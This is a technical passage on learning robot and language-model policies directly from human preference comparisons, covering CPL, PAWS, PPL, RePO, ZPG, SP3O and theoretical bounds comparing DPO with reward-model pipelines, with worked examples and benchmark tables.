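With $\lambda=0.5$ and a temperature of 1, the original probabilities in the drawer example give $0.2/(0.2+\sqrt{0.1}) \approx 0.39$ and a loss of 0.948. After the tenfold reduction, the fraction falls to $0.002/(0.002+\sqrt{0.001}) \approx 0.06$ and the loss rises to 2.82. Training therefore favours the policy that keeps its probability on recorded actions. In the example with three actions, the average loss is 0.88 for the policy that never lifts the handle and 1.43 for the one that usually does. Without the extra weight, both policies have a loss of 0.69.

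Raising both segments' scores by the same amount $\delta$ now increases the gap between them by $(1-\lambda)\delta$, whereas in ordinary CPL the two increases cancel. Hejna and colleagues use this to prove that if two comparisons have the same ordinary CPL loss, the one whose segments are more probable under the policy has the lower new loss.

The correction slightly distorts the fit. Suppose pulling and jiggling are the only actions and people choose pulling three times out of four. Ordinary CPL learns a probability of 0.75 for pulling, while the version with $\lambda=0.5$ learns about 0.77.

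The new loss also leaves part of the problem unsolved. If the preferred actions keep their probabilities and the product of the rejected segment's action probabilities falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss drops from 0.948 to 0.147. In a state that occurs only in rejected segments, training can still move probability to actions that nobody has judged. The squared-distance version for robot arms has a similar weakness. Suppose that, for a single joint, the preferred action in some state is 0.6 and the rejected one is 0.2. With $\lambda=1$, the loss keeps falling however far the recommended action moves past 0.6. With $\lambda=0.5$, the best recommendation is 1.0, which is as far above the preferred action as the rejected one is below it.

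Hejna and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$ in their main experiments. On Drawer Open, CPL worked reasonably well with every value they tried, though more tuning would have raised its success rate. They also tried to keep the policy near the data by adding a behaviour-cloning term to the loss and by measuring probabilities against a reference policy, but using $\lambda$ to reduce the weight of the rejected segment worked best overall. Training the policy by behaviour cloning before using the comparisons helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They suspect it helps mainly where unfamiliar actions are most harmful.

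All these measures assume that familiar actions are safer, because the comparisons contain no evidence either way. If lifting the handle is the best way to open the drawer, a policy that stays close to the data will not discover this. An agent that keeps collecting comparisons can find out by trying it. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* sets $\lambda$ to 1 in its online experiments because new rollouts bring unfamiliar actions into the comparisons.

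### Which step earned the preference

Advantages are ambiguous in the same way as the rewards in the first drawer example, because a comparison constrains their total over a segment but not how that total is divided among the steps. Suppose the arm reaches, grips and pulls, and the comparisons imply that the three advantages sum to −1. A network might learn advantages of 0, −1 and 0, where the grip accounts for the whole total, or −0.9, 0 and −0.1, where the reach accounts for most of it.

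Taranovic and colleagues designed PAWS, short for preference learning with advantage-weighted segments, to avoid using these single-step scores when training the policy. It works in three steps:

1. A network learns an advantage $A(s,a)$ for every state and action by fitting the regret preference model to the comparisons.
2. The algorithm adds up the advantages in each recorded segment $\sigma$ and gives the whole segment the weight $w(\sigma)=\exp(A(\sigma)/\eta)$.
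3. The policy imitates all the recorded actions, each with the weight of its segment.

With $\eta=1$, weighting each step separately would give weights of 1, 0.37 and 1 to the reach, grip and pull under one set of advantages, and 0.41, 1 and 0.90 under the other. PAWS gives every action in the segment a weight of 0.37 under both sets, so the policy is the same whichever set the network happens to learn.

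The exponential comes from an optimisation problem in which PAWS looks for the distribution over segments with the highest average advantage within a set distance of the recorded data. The solution multiplies each segment's original probability by $\exp(A(\sigma)/\eta)$, where a smaller $\eta$ allows a larger departure from the data. A good value of $\eta$ is hard to guess, so Taranovic and colleagues choose it using the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights.

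If four segments have total advantages of 0, −1, −2 and −3, the effective sample size with $\eta=1$ is about 2.1, so the policy learns roughly as much as it would from two equally weighted segments. With $\eta=0.5$, the effective sample size falls to 1.3. On the robot-arm tasks, PAWS adjusts $\eta$ until the effective sample size is 10% of the data. In tests on three of these tasks, 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but a larger percentage worked better with only 50.

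PAWS trains an advantage network that gives each state and action a number and learns from comparisons, just as a reward model does, so it is not a direct method in the sense used here. It does remove the reinforcement learning that usually follows, since it trains no critic and passes no values between steps.

### Weighting segments or single steps

Taranovic and colleagues tested how much the weighting matters on ten Meta-World tasks. For each task, they took equal amounts of data from four stages of one agent's training, from poor to nearly expert. A program compared 64-step segments by how probable their actions were under the best of the four policies. They then trained one policy with segment weights and another with weights for single steps, using either a simple network or a transformer to predict the advantages. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

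| Comparisons | Segment weights, simple network | Segment weights, transformer | Single-step weights, simple network | Single-step weights, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 52 | 40 | 44 |
| 500 | 78 | 78 | 67 | 63 |

With 500 comparisons, segment weights improved the result by 11 to 15 percentage points. The largest difference was on Door Open, where the transformer version succeeded in 96% of trials with segment weights and 64% with single-step weights. On Lever Pull, the two kinds of weights did about equally well.

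In a further test, the transformer was trained once, on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, and only the length of the pieces that received a common weight was changed. The success rate was 78.2% with the full 64 steps, 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The advantage network's training was the same in every case, so the decline must come from how the policy used the network's scores.

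The researchers also checked whether the learned policies ranked the actions within a segment as the expert did. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, segment weights averaged 0.22 and single-step weights 0.05. Segment weights scored higher on nine of the ten tasks, but 0.22 is still weak agreement. On Sweep Into, the score was 0.00 even though the policy succeeded in 74% of trials. PAWS reduces the harm from uncertain credit assignment, but it doesn't identify which steps should get the credit.

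The recorded data suited this approach. Segments from a nearly expert policy are usually good throughout, and those from a beginner are usually poor throughout, so a single weight describes either kind fairly well. Taranovic and colleagues argue that such data resemble recordings of people with different levels of skill. They expect single-step weights to do better if independent random noise mixes good and bad actions within a segment. PAWS would have the same difficulty with a recording in which a person makes a clumsy detour and then opens the drawer well, because it imitates the detour as strongly as the pull.

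### How far CPL shares the problem

CPL has no separate advantage network, but a comparison still determines only a sum of log-probabilities, while the policy has to act one step at a time. In the drawer comparison, a policy with probabilities of 0.5 for closing the gripper and 0.4 for pulling has the same loss as one with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.8, because both products are 0.2. The second policy, however, closes the gripper only half as often. The claim by Taranovic and colleagues that CPL and similar methods implicitly avoid the problem of assigning credit is therefore only partly true.

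With a discount factor of 1, a CPL comparison pushes all the log-probabilities in a segment by the same amount. When a reward network is trained on partial returns, a comparison also pushes its per-step rewards equally, so neither method can identify the important step from a single comparison. If CPL divides the total badly among the steps, the error affects the actions in that segment and in similar states, but CPL, unlike P-IQL, has no critic to carry the error to earlier states.

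If a rejected segment contains a good grip followed by a bad pull, CPL makes both actions less likely, while PAWS imitates both with a low weight. CPL can therefore move probability from a good action to one that nobody has judged, which PAWS avoids.

Other comparisons can correct the mistake if they include the good grip alongside different actions. If the grip occurs in eight preferred segments and three rejected ones, the combined effect of training on them will probably favour it. Continuous robot states almost never repeat exactly, so this depends on the network treating similar states alike. Comparing the same segments again gives more precise estimates of their totals but doesn't show how to divide those totals among the steps. In the PAWS benchmark, CPL succeeded in 68% of trials with 500 comparisons, about as often as the policies trained with single-step weights.

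### When the same action comes from different policies

An action may look good or bad depending on what the robot does afterwards. Suppose a robot can carry a parcel through a narrow passage or take a longer way round. A skilled policy earns 20 points through the passage and 10 by going round. A clumsy policy also earns 10 by going round, but it gets stuck in the passage and earns nothing there. A person who considers how each policy will finish prefers the passage for the skilled policy and the longer route for the clumsy one.

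If the dataset contains equal numbers of both comparisons and does not record which policy was acting, the passage is preferred half the time. CPL then gives the two routes equal probability, as if the passage's outcome were random. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (PPL) uses the term *likelihood mismatch* for this error, in which the algorithm attributes a difference between the policies to chance in the environment.

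To avoid this error, PPL replaces CPL's optimal advantage with the negative regret of the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which is $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)-V^*(s)$. The two scores differ by $Q^*(s,a)-Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$, the value lost because the behaviour policy takes the later decisions. PPL's main theorem expresses this loss without the reward function, in the maximum-entropy setting that CPL uses:

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\!\left[\sum_{l>0}\gamma^l D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_b(\cdot\mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_l)\big)\right].$$

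Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the $s_l$ are the states the behaviour policy reaches after the action. Replacing the unknown optimal policy $\pi^*$ with the learned policy $\pi_\theta$ gives a loss that can be minimized directly on the comparisons.

Suppose an arm reaches for the handle, which the optimal policy does with probability 0.9, and has one decision left. The optimal policy then pulls with probability 0.9 and lets go with probability 0.1, while the behaviour policy does each half the time. The divergence at that decision is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx 0.51$. With a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, CPL scores the reach at $\ln 0.9\approx -0.11$ for both policies. PPL also scores it at $-0.11$ for the optimal policy, but at $-0.11-0.9\times0.51\approx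 -0.57$ for the behaviour policy.

### What the extra term does in practice

Calculating the divergence exactly would require new rollouts from every recorded step. PPL uses the next $L$ steps of the recorded segment instead, so the score of step $t$ becomes

$$\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})-\log\pi_b(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})\big],$$

multiplied by the temperature. When these scores are added over a segment, each action's log-probability under the learned policy counts once for its own step and again as part of the future of earlier steps. Actions near the start count about once, and those after the first $L$ steps count twice. The probabilities under the behaviour policy are fixed numbers. They change how surprising an answer looks, and therefore how strongly it affects the policy, but they never reverse the direction of a push.

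PPL needs a *policy label* for each segment, which in practice is the probability that the behaviour policy gave to each recorded action. A program can easily save these probabilities as it collects data, but an old dataset or a recording of a human operator may not include them. PPL can then use a *pseudo-label*, which is a guess that the behaviour policy was certain to take the recorded actions. This removes the terms with $\pi_b$, leaving CPL with more weight on later steps.

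### PPL on uniform and mixed data

The PPL experiments used the six Meta-World tasks from the CPL study. The uniform datasets came from one policy that succeeded about half the time, and the mixed datasets added data from a second policy that succeeded about 20% of the time. A program used an expert agent's value function to label 64-step segments. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged here over the six tasks. "Imitation" in the table means behaviour cloning on the preferred segments.

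| Dataset | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, dense comparisons | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Uniform, sparse comparisons | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed, dense comparisons | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed, sparse comparisons | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

CPL did worse than P-IQL in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and its average was below that of plain imitation on all four datasets. PPL beat P-IQL in 14 combinations while using about 6% as many parameters. Much of PPL's average lead over P-IQL came from Bin Picking, where it succeeded in 83.8% of trials on the mixed, sparse dataset, compared with 48.0% for P-IQL and 18.0% for CPL. Its average lead over the other five tasks was 0.7 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. PPL did worse than P-IQL on Door Open with every dataset.

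Confusion between policies cannot explain most of CPL's deficit, because PPL was already 17 to 21 points ahead on the uniform data, where every segment came from the same policy. Mixing the policies widened the gap by only five or six points. Using pseudo-labels to guess the behaviour policy's probabilities reduced PPL's performance only slightly on uniform data, so most of its lead there did not require knowing them. On mixed data, guessing caused a substantial drop, which is better evidence that knowing the probabilities helps when several policies produced the segments.

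The datasets also differed from those in the CPL study. Hejna and colleagues had cut each rollout short after a success so that the later steps would not dominate the segments, but the PPL experiments kept those steps. The PPL experiments also skipped a procedure that made the expert's value estimates more accurate on the recorded data, so their labels may have been noisier. When both methods trained on the original CPL datasets, PPL averaged 65.0% with dense comparisons and 63.1% with sparse ones, and a new run of CPL averaged 64.0% and 61.9%. CPL seems more sensitive than PPL to data preparation, but these experiments do not show which change harmed it most.

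### Regret for language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to models that write out their reasoning in steps. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with other choices the writer could have made. A reward for the steps so far captures neither the continuation nor the alternatives. The argument draws on psychological research, but the experiments do not test it on people. In the mathematics data the preferred answer is the correct one, and the other dataset is synthetic.

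Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), adds a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to PPL's score. For a reasoning step $o_t$ that follows the text $q_{<t}$, the negative regret is

$$\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(o_t\mid q_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t\mid q_{<t})}-\bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi^*;\,q_{<t},o_t)\right],$$

where $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the discounted sum of future divergences from PPL's theorem. The first term is the score used by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The second lowers the score of a step if the model that wrote it was likely to continue badly. As in PPL, the algorithm estimates this term from the rest of the recorded response.

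RePO mostly outperforms DPO, but Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from labels that mark single responses as good or bad, often does as well as RePO. Kim and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on about 69,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they measured accuracies of 65.5% for RePO, 56.7% for DPO and 67.4% for KTO. On Arena-Hard, where another language model judges the responses, the same base model scored 60.1 with RePO, 44.5 with DPO and 63.9 with KTO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, RePO scored slightly higher than KTO on MATH but not on Arena-Hard.

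Guessing the policy labels did little harm in mathematics, where a single model had written all the training solutions. With pseudo-labels, RePO reached 65.7% on MATH, slightly above its result with true labels. The general preference data came from four models, and there the true labels helped more on AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a language model as judge. They raised the smaller model's length-adjusted win rate from 35.0% to 36.6%. On Arena-Hard, they changed each model's result by less than one point. Pseudo-labels also let a model learn from the responses of another model that divides text into different units, where the recorded probabilities do not match the learner's units.

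Kim and colleagues also tested whether RePO already accounts for unfinished solutions. They removed the last 16 to 80 units of text from correct solutions, including the answer, and added 30,000 comparisons in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the extra comparisons raised the smaller model's accuracy with DPO from 72.6% to 77.7%. With RePO, its accuracy was 80.5% before and 80.3% after. This suggests that the model had already learned from the regret score what it learned with DPO only from the extra comparisons, at least for solutions that stop before the answer.

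## Updating the policy online from fresh comparisons

An agent that keeps collecting comparisons can try actions missing from a fixed dataset and have a person judge the results. Fresh comparisons can also supply a *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises expected return fastest. Standard algorithms calculate this direction from rewards, usually with a critic.

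### Perturbing the policy

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, use people's answers to measure how the policy's value changes when its parameters move. Their algorithm, ZPG, repeats five steps:

1. It picks a random direction $v$ of length 1 and adds $\mu v$ to the policy's parameters, where $\mu$ is a small distance.
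2. It runs the original and the perturbed policy and collects $N$ pairs of rollouts, with one rollout from each policy.
3. For each pair, $M$ people choose the better rollout, and the algorithm records the share $p_n$ who chose the perturbed policy's.
4. It converts each share into a difference in return and averages the $N$ differences.
5. It moves the parameters along $v$ if the average is positive and the opposite way if it is negative, with a larger step for a larger difference.

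The preference model uses a *link function* to turn a difference in return into the probability of a choice. Step 4 inverts this function to convert a share of wins into a difference in return. Under the logistic link of the Bradley-Terry model, a share $p$ corresponds to a difference of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so a 70% share of wins gives $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ and a 30% share gives $-0.85$. A unanimous answer would give an infinite difference, so the algorithm first trims shares that are too close to 0 or 1.

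Because the link function is nonlinear, converting each pair's votes to a difference and then averaging gives a different result from pooling the votes first. If the perturbed policy wins 90% of the votes on one pair and 50% on another, the differences are 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10. Pooling the votes first would give 70% and a difference of only 0.85.

With $d$ parameters, the gradient estimate is

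$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)v.$$

The factor $d$ compensates for testing only one direction at a time. The distance $\mu$ cannot be too small, because dividing by it magnifies errors in the shares. With 100 raters and two equally good rollouts, the share typically falls between 45% and 55%, which produces an error of up to 0.2 in the difference. The resulting error in the slope along $v$ is up to 2 when $\mu = 0.1$ and up to 20 when $\mu = 0.01$.

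Zhang and Ying prove that, for rollouts of $H$ steps and $T$ updates, the expected squared length of the true gradient is at most of the order of

$$d\left(\frac{H}{T}+d\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}+H\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}\right).$$

This goes to zero as the numbers of updates, raters and rollout pairs grow. A zero gradient means that the policy is *stationary*, so no small change to its parameters would improve it at first order, but a very different policy may still be better. The proof allows for randomness in the environment, and the return does not have to be a sum of per-step rewards. However, the number of answers needed for the guarantee grows with the eighth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the size of the policy multiplies the number of answers by more than 256. In practice, far fewer may be enough.

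Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a five-by-five grid where each move had a 40% chance of being reversed. The policy had 100 parameters, but each update used 1,000 pairs of rollouts and 1,000 simulated raters per pair, or a million answers. ZPG's final policy earned 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a policy trained by fitting a reward model and then running PPO. Both figures have a margin of about 0.09, so the advantage is small. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adopts the same general class of link functions for tasks with safety limits, where people also judge whether a single rollout was harmless.

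### When the link function is unknown

ZPG's conversion is correct only if the algorithm knows how differences in return affect people's choices. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removes this requirement by using only the majority vote. The algorithm steps along $v$ if most answers favour the perturbed policy and in the opposite direction otherwise, so a 70% majority has the same effect as a 95% one.

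The majority can prefer the worse policy, though. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 5 with probability 0.15, 2 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The second policy averages 1.25, but a rater who always picks the higher return prefers it only 40% of the time. A majority vote discards the sizes of the differences in return. If raters' answers follow a logistic model and there are enough raters, ZPG could recover the three possible differences (4, 1 and −1) and their probability-weighted average, 0.25.

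Zhang and Ying suggest showing raters batches of rollouts and asking which batch is better on average. As the batches grow, chance matters less and the vote becomes a better guide to the policies' values. But people may be unable to average many rollouts in their heads, which would limit the batch size.

In tests on two simulated walking robots, each update used one pair of rollouts and 101 simulated raters. All the methods started from a policy that imitated an expert and then made 1,000 updates. The raters followed either a logistic or a linear link function, but every method that required a specified link function used the logistic one. Online DPO, listed in the table, applies the Direct Preference Optimization loss to new comparisons at each update.

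| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

The wrong link function reduced ZPG's return by about 390 on HalfCheetah and 250 on Hopper, but reduced Sign-SZPO's by only about 50 on each. ZPG still learned useful behaviour because the wrong link function changed the size of its steps but not their direction. The reward model's poor result is weaker evidence about two-stage pipelines in general, because the researchers trained the model before the policy updates, on rollouts from the starting policy. Christiano and colleagues kept updating theirs as the policy changed.

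### Using a second response as the baseline

A random direction is a poor guide to improvement when the policy has many parameters. With about 6,000 parameters, as in these robot tests, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the true gradient is typically about 0.01. An algorithm can do better by calculating how each parameter affects the probabilities of the actions in a rollout, then using the comparisons only to determine which actions to make more likely.

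Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, derived a gradient of this kind for language models. Their method, P3O, treats a whole response as one action. An ordinary policy gradient changes the log-probability of a response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, which PPO obtains from a critic. P3O instead uses the reward of a second response to the same prompt as the baseline. If both responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ come from the current policy, the gradient is

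$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}\right].$$

Rewards of 3 and 2 produce the same update as rewards of 103 and 102. A PPO critic would first have to learn the extra 100, even though comparisons between responses provide no information about it.

Wu and colleagues took the reward differences from a trained reward model, so the original P3O removes the critic but is not a direct method, although Assmus and colleagues describe it as free of a reward model. P3O's formula needs only a difference in reward, however, and ZPG's conversion can supply one from people's answers. In the original tests, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57% of the time.

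### Comparing segments with SP3O

SP3O, the August 2026 method of Assmus and colleagues, combines this conversion with a version of P3O for tasks with many steps. It assumes that raters judge the rewards in a segment plus their estimate of how the same policy would continue. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm saves a copy of the current policy as the reference policy and runs it.
2. It cuts the rollouts into segments of $L$ steps and pairs them at random.
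3. Several raters compare each pair, and the algorithm converts their share of wins into an estimated difference $D$.
4. It makes several updates to the policy from these differences, then starts the next round with new rollouts.

For segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, each update tries to increase

$$D\prod_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)},$$

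where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy just before the update. Only the probabilities for the first segment change during the update. The algorithm therefore also uses each pair in reverse order, with $-D$ in place of $D$, which requires no further answers.

The ratios allow the algorithm to reuse answers after the policy changes. Suppose the probabilities of the first segment's two actions have risen from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.44. The segment is now $1.1\times1.1=1.21$ times as likely, so its result counts 21% more. If the second segment's probabilities have not changed, a difference of 0.85 contributes about 1.03.

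If every action's probability rises by 10% in a long segment, the product of their ratios is 6.7 after 20 steps and 117 after 50, so a few segments could dominate the update. SP3O therefore uses PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to push an action's ratio outside a set range, here 0.8 to 1.2. If $D$ is positive and an action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.65, its ratio of 1.3 counts as 1.2, and a further increase brings no benefit. Clipping applies to each action separately, so the product over a 20-step segment can still reach 38.

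### Why the starting states can differ

In P3O, both responses answer the same prompt, so neither starts with an advantage. In SP3O, the two segments may start from different states, such as one with the gripper on the drawer handle and the other with the gripper across the table. Raters will tend to prefer the first, even if the arm then does something useless.

This head start does not favour any particular action when averaged over many pairs. Suppose the policy pulls half the time and jiggles half the time when the gripper is on the handle. The head start gives both actions the same extra credit, so its effects on their probabilities cancel, leaving only the difference between what pulling and jiggling achieve. The score of the other segment also cancels, because the algorithm chooses that segment independently of the action.

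Assmus and colleagues prove that, with accurate estimates of the future, the average gradient from segments is $1-\gamma^L$ times the gradient for the whole task. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and segments of $L = 20$ steps, the segment gradient points in the same direction but is 0.18 times as long. The proof requires starting states drawn in proportion to how often the policy visits them, with later visits discounted. The result is exact only while the policy still equals the reference policy. Individual comparisons are also noisier when one segment starts in a better state than the other, so the algorithm still needs many pairs.

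### Choosing the segment length

Short segments give the algorithm more comparisons for the same amount of viewing, but they depend more on the rater's guess about the future. For raters who watch $N$ steps per update, Assmus and colleagues bound the error in the policy's estimated value by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

Here $\nu$ is the largest possible error in a rater's estimate of future returns, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the error from having a limited number of segments. Lengthening the segments from 5 to 20 steps doubles this term, because the same viewing budget covers a quarter as many segments. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same change reduces the weight on the rater's error from 0.96 to 0.83. Longer segments are therefore most useful when raters can watch enough steps to keep the first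 term small.

An experiment on HalfCheetah was consistent with this. Assmus and colleagues tried lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six viewing budgets, averaging over 4,000 runs, and the best length rose with the budget. However, the rater was simulated, and its errors about the future came from chance and a limited view ahead. A person might misjudge the policy in a consistent way, so the best lengths for human raters could be quite different.

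### Robot experiments with simulated raters

The main experiments used the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Each method started from random parameters and made 100 updates, with 10 rollouts per update. Assmus and colleagues varied the length of the rollouts and repeated each test 100 times. They compared SP3O, using segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps, against ZPG, online DPO and a version of P3O that learned from preferences between whole rollouts.

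| Robot | Average reward per step as rollouts became longer |
|---|---|
| Ant | SP3O and online DPO improved, P3O stayed level, ZPG declined |
| HalfCheetah | SP3O and P3O stayed level, online DPO and ZPG declined |
| Swimmer | SP3O improved, the other three declined |

With the longest rollouts, at least one version of SP3O beat all the other methods on every robot. This supports comparing segments in long tasks, although counting the best of three versions favors SP3O. The researchers left out robots whose episodes often end early. They also did not test a reward model, so the experiments do not show whether SP3O is better than the two-stage pipeline.

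A program supplied all the answers, 50 for every pair. The conversion needs repeated answers because a single answer gives a share of either 0 or 1. Even 50 answers leave considerable uncertainty. If the true share is 70%, the observed share will typically be between about 63% and 77%, which converts to a difference between 0.55 and 1.18.

The researchers had the rater see about the same number of steps for SP3O as for the methods that compared whole rollouts, but the number of answers differed. For rollouts of 1,000 steps, online DPO and P3O used 45 pairs per update. SP3O with 20-step segments used 2,250 pairs, or 112,500 answers per update and 11.25 million over the whole run. At four seconds per answer, roughly the time people took in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the whole run would take 12,500 hours of rating.

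### Making a language model less toxic

Assmus and colleagues also trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. In each of 2,000 training steps, the model wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens for each of eight prompts. SP3O compared sentences, while P3O and online DPO compared whole continuations. The preferences came from Detoxify, a program trained to recognise toxic language, which scored the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1. A sentence or continuation won if its score was at least 0.05 lower than the other's.

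For the same amount of change from the original model, SP3O's text was less toxic than online DPO's and about as toxic as P3O's. When the researchers allowed continuations of 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than it had with shorter ones, while online DPO and P3O reduced it more slowly. Longer continuations contain more sentences, so they gave SP3O more comparisons per training step.

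This experiment tests less of the method than the robot tasks do. SP3O and P3O recorded each difference as +1 or −1, so there was no share of wins to convert. The scores also covered only the text being compared and included no estimate of what the model would write next. SP3O did not train a reward model, but Detoxify is a learned scoring model.

### The need for answers throughout training

Assmus and colleagues say that SP3O's main limitation is its constant need for comparisons, and that this restricts it to tasks where feedback is easy to get. SP3O trains on each set of answers for a few passes and then replaces it, because the ratios become unreliable as the policy moves away from its reference. For a physical robot, the delay may matter as much as the number of answers, since training has to wait for raters after every batch of rollouts.

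They suggest replacing the person with a fixed rule or another AI system, or collecting comparisons for only the most informative pairs. Another option is to train a model to predict people's preferences between segments, but this would bring back some of the problems of a reward model. Zhang and Ying suggest reusing earlier answers by carrying part of each update over to the next.

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) presents Hedged Policy Iteration, an algorithm that scores each state and action by how strongly a user prefers it, on average, to the policy's other recent behaviour. A critic then adds up these scores over time. The method can handle cyclic preferences, for which it seeks a policy that no other policy beats on average. But comparing every step of a 2,048-step rollout with every other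 step requires about two million comparisons, and each must also measure how strong the preference is.

In the main tests, a program calculated these strengths. The researchers also trained preference models on previously collected data and used them to answer the algorithm's queries. They found similar gains in learning speed over an earlier method that learns from pairwise preferences. Using a preference model removes the need to question people during training, but the policy then depends on how well the model judges new behaviour.

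*OHP-RL* (2026) learns robot manipulation partly from a person's interventions while the robot is working, which reduces the need to ask separate questions about preferences. Each intervention indicates that the person prefers their own action to the robot's. The method also uses a task reward, so human feedback does not have to define the whole goal.

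## How much preference data each route needs

Training a policy directly may take more comparisons than fitting a reward model, because a reward model only has to score what happens at each step, while the best action also depends on what can happen later. Most of the theory on this question concerns Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in the one-step case, where the agent gives a single response to a prompt.

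### Bounds for a simple reward and a complex policy

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two-stage pipeline with DPO when people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. After $n$ comparisons, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible one by

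$$\text{two-stage:}\quad O\big(\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{\text{opt}}\|\mu)\big)+\tilde\Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\right), \qquad \text{DPO:}\quad O\big(\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{\text{opt}}\|\mu)\big)+\Theta\!\left(\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\right).$$

Here $\pi^{\text{opt}}$ is the best policy, $\mu$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from $\mu$. The symbol $O$ denotes an upper bound, and $\Theta$ denotes a rate that no analysis can improve in the worst case. Both omit constant factors, and a tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted too.

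The first term is the performance lost by staying near the reference policy. The two-stage pipeline can remove it by setting $\beta$ to zero, but DPO cannot, because its second term would become infinite. DPO does best with $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes its second term $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. As $n$ grows, the two routes then improve at the same rate, and the main difference is that the two-stage pipeline's error depends on the number of reward features, while DPO's depends on the number of policy features.

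Suppose 10 features describe the reward for opening a drawer, and the policy needs 1,000. With 1,000 comparisons, and ignoring constants, the two-stage term is $\sqrt{10/1{,}000}=0.1$ and the DPO term is 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 in this analysis, so a bound of 1 on the shortfall guarantees nothing. DPO needs 100,000 comparisons to reduce its term to 0.1, a hundred times as many.

Nika and colleagues also point out that DPO's term shrinks faster than the two-stage pipeline's if $\beta$ stays fixed. If both routes have 10 features and $\beta=0.1$, the two terms are equal at 1,000 comparisons. At 10,000, DPO's is 0.01 and the pipeline's is 0.03. But with $\beta$ fixed, more data does not reduce the first term, so DPO approaches a policy that is still too close to the reference.

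The full bounds also depend on how well the comparisons cover the features. If both responses in every pair use the same grip, the answers contain no information about grips, and the bound becomes loose. Covering 1,000 policy features is harder than covering 10 reward features.

### When one of the models is too simple

The advantage of fitting a reward first depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward. If the best weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by up to 0.05, Nika and colleagues' bound for the two-stage pipeline includes an extra 0.1 that more data cannot remove. Lowering $\beta$ as the data grow can shrink the corresponding term in the bound for DPO.

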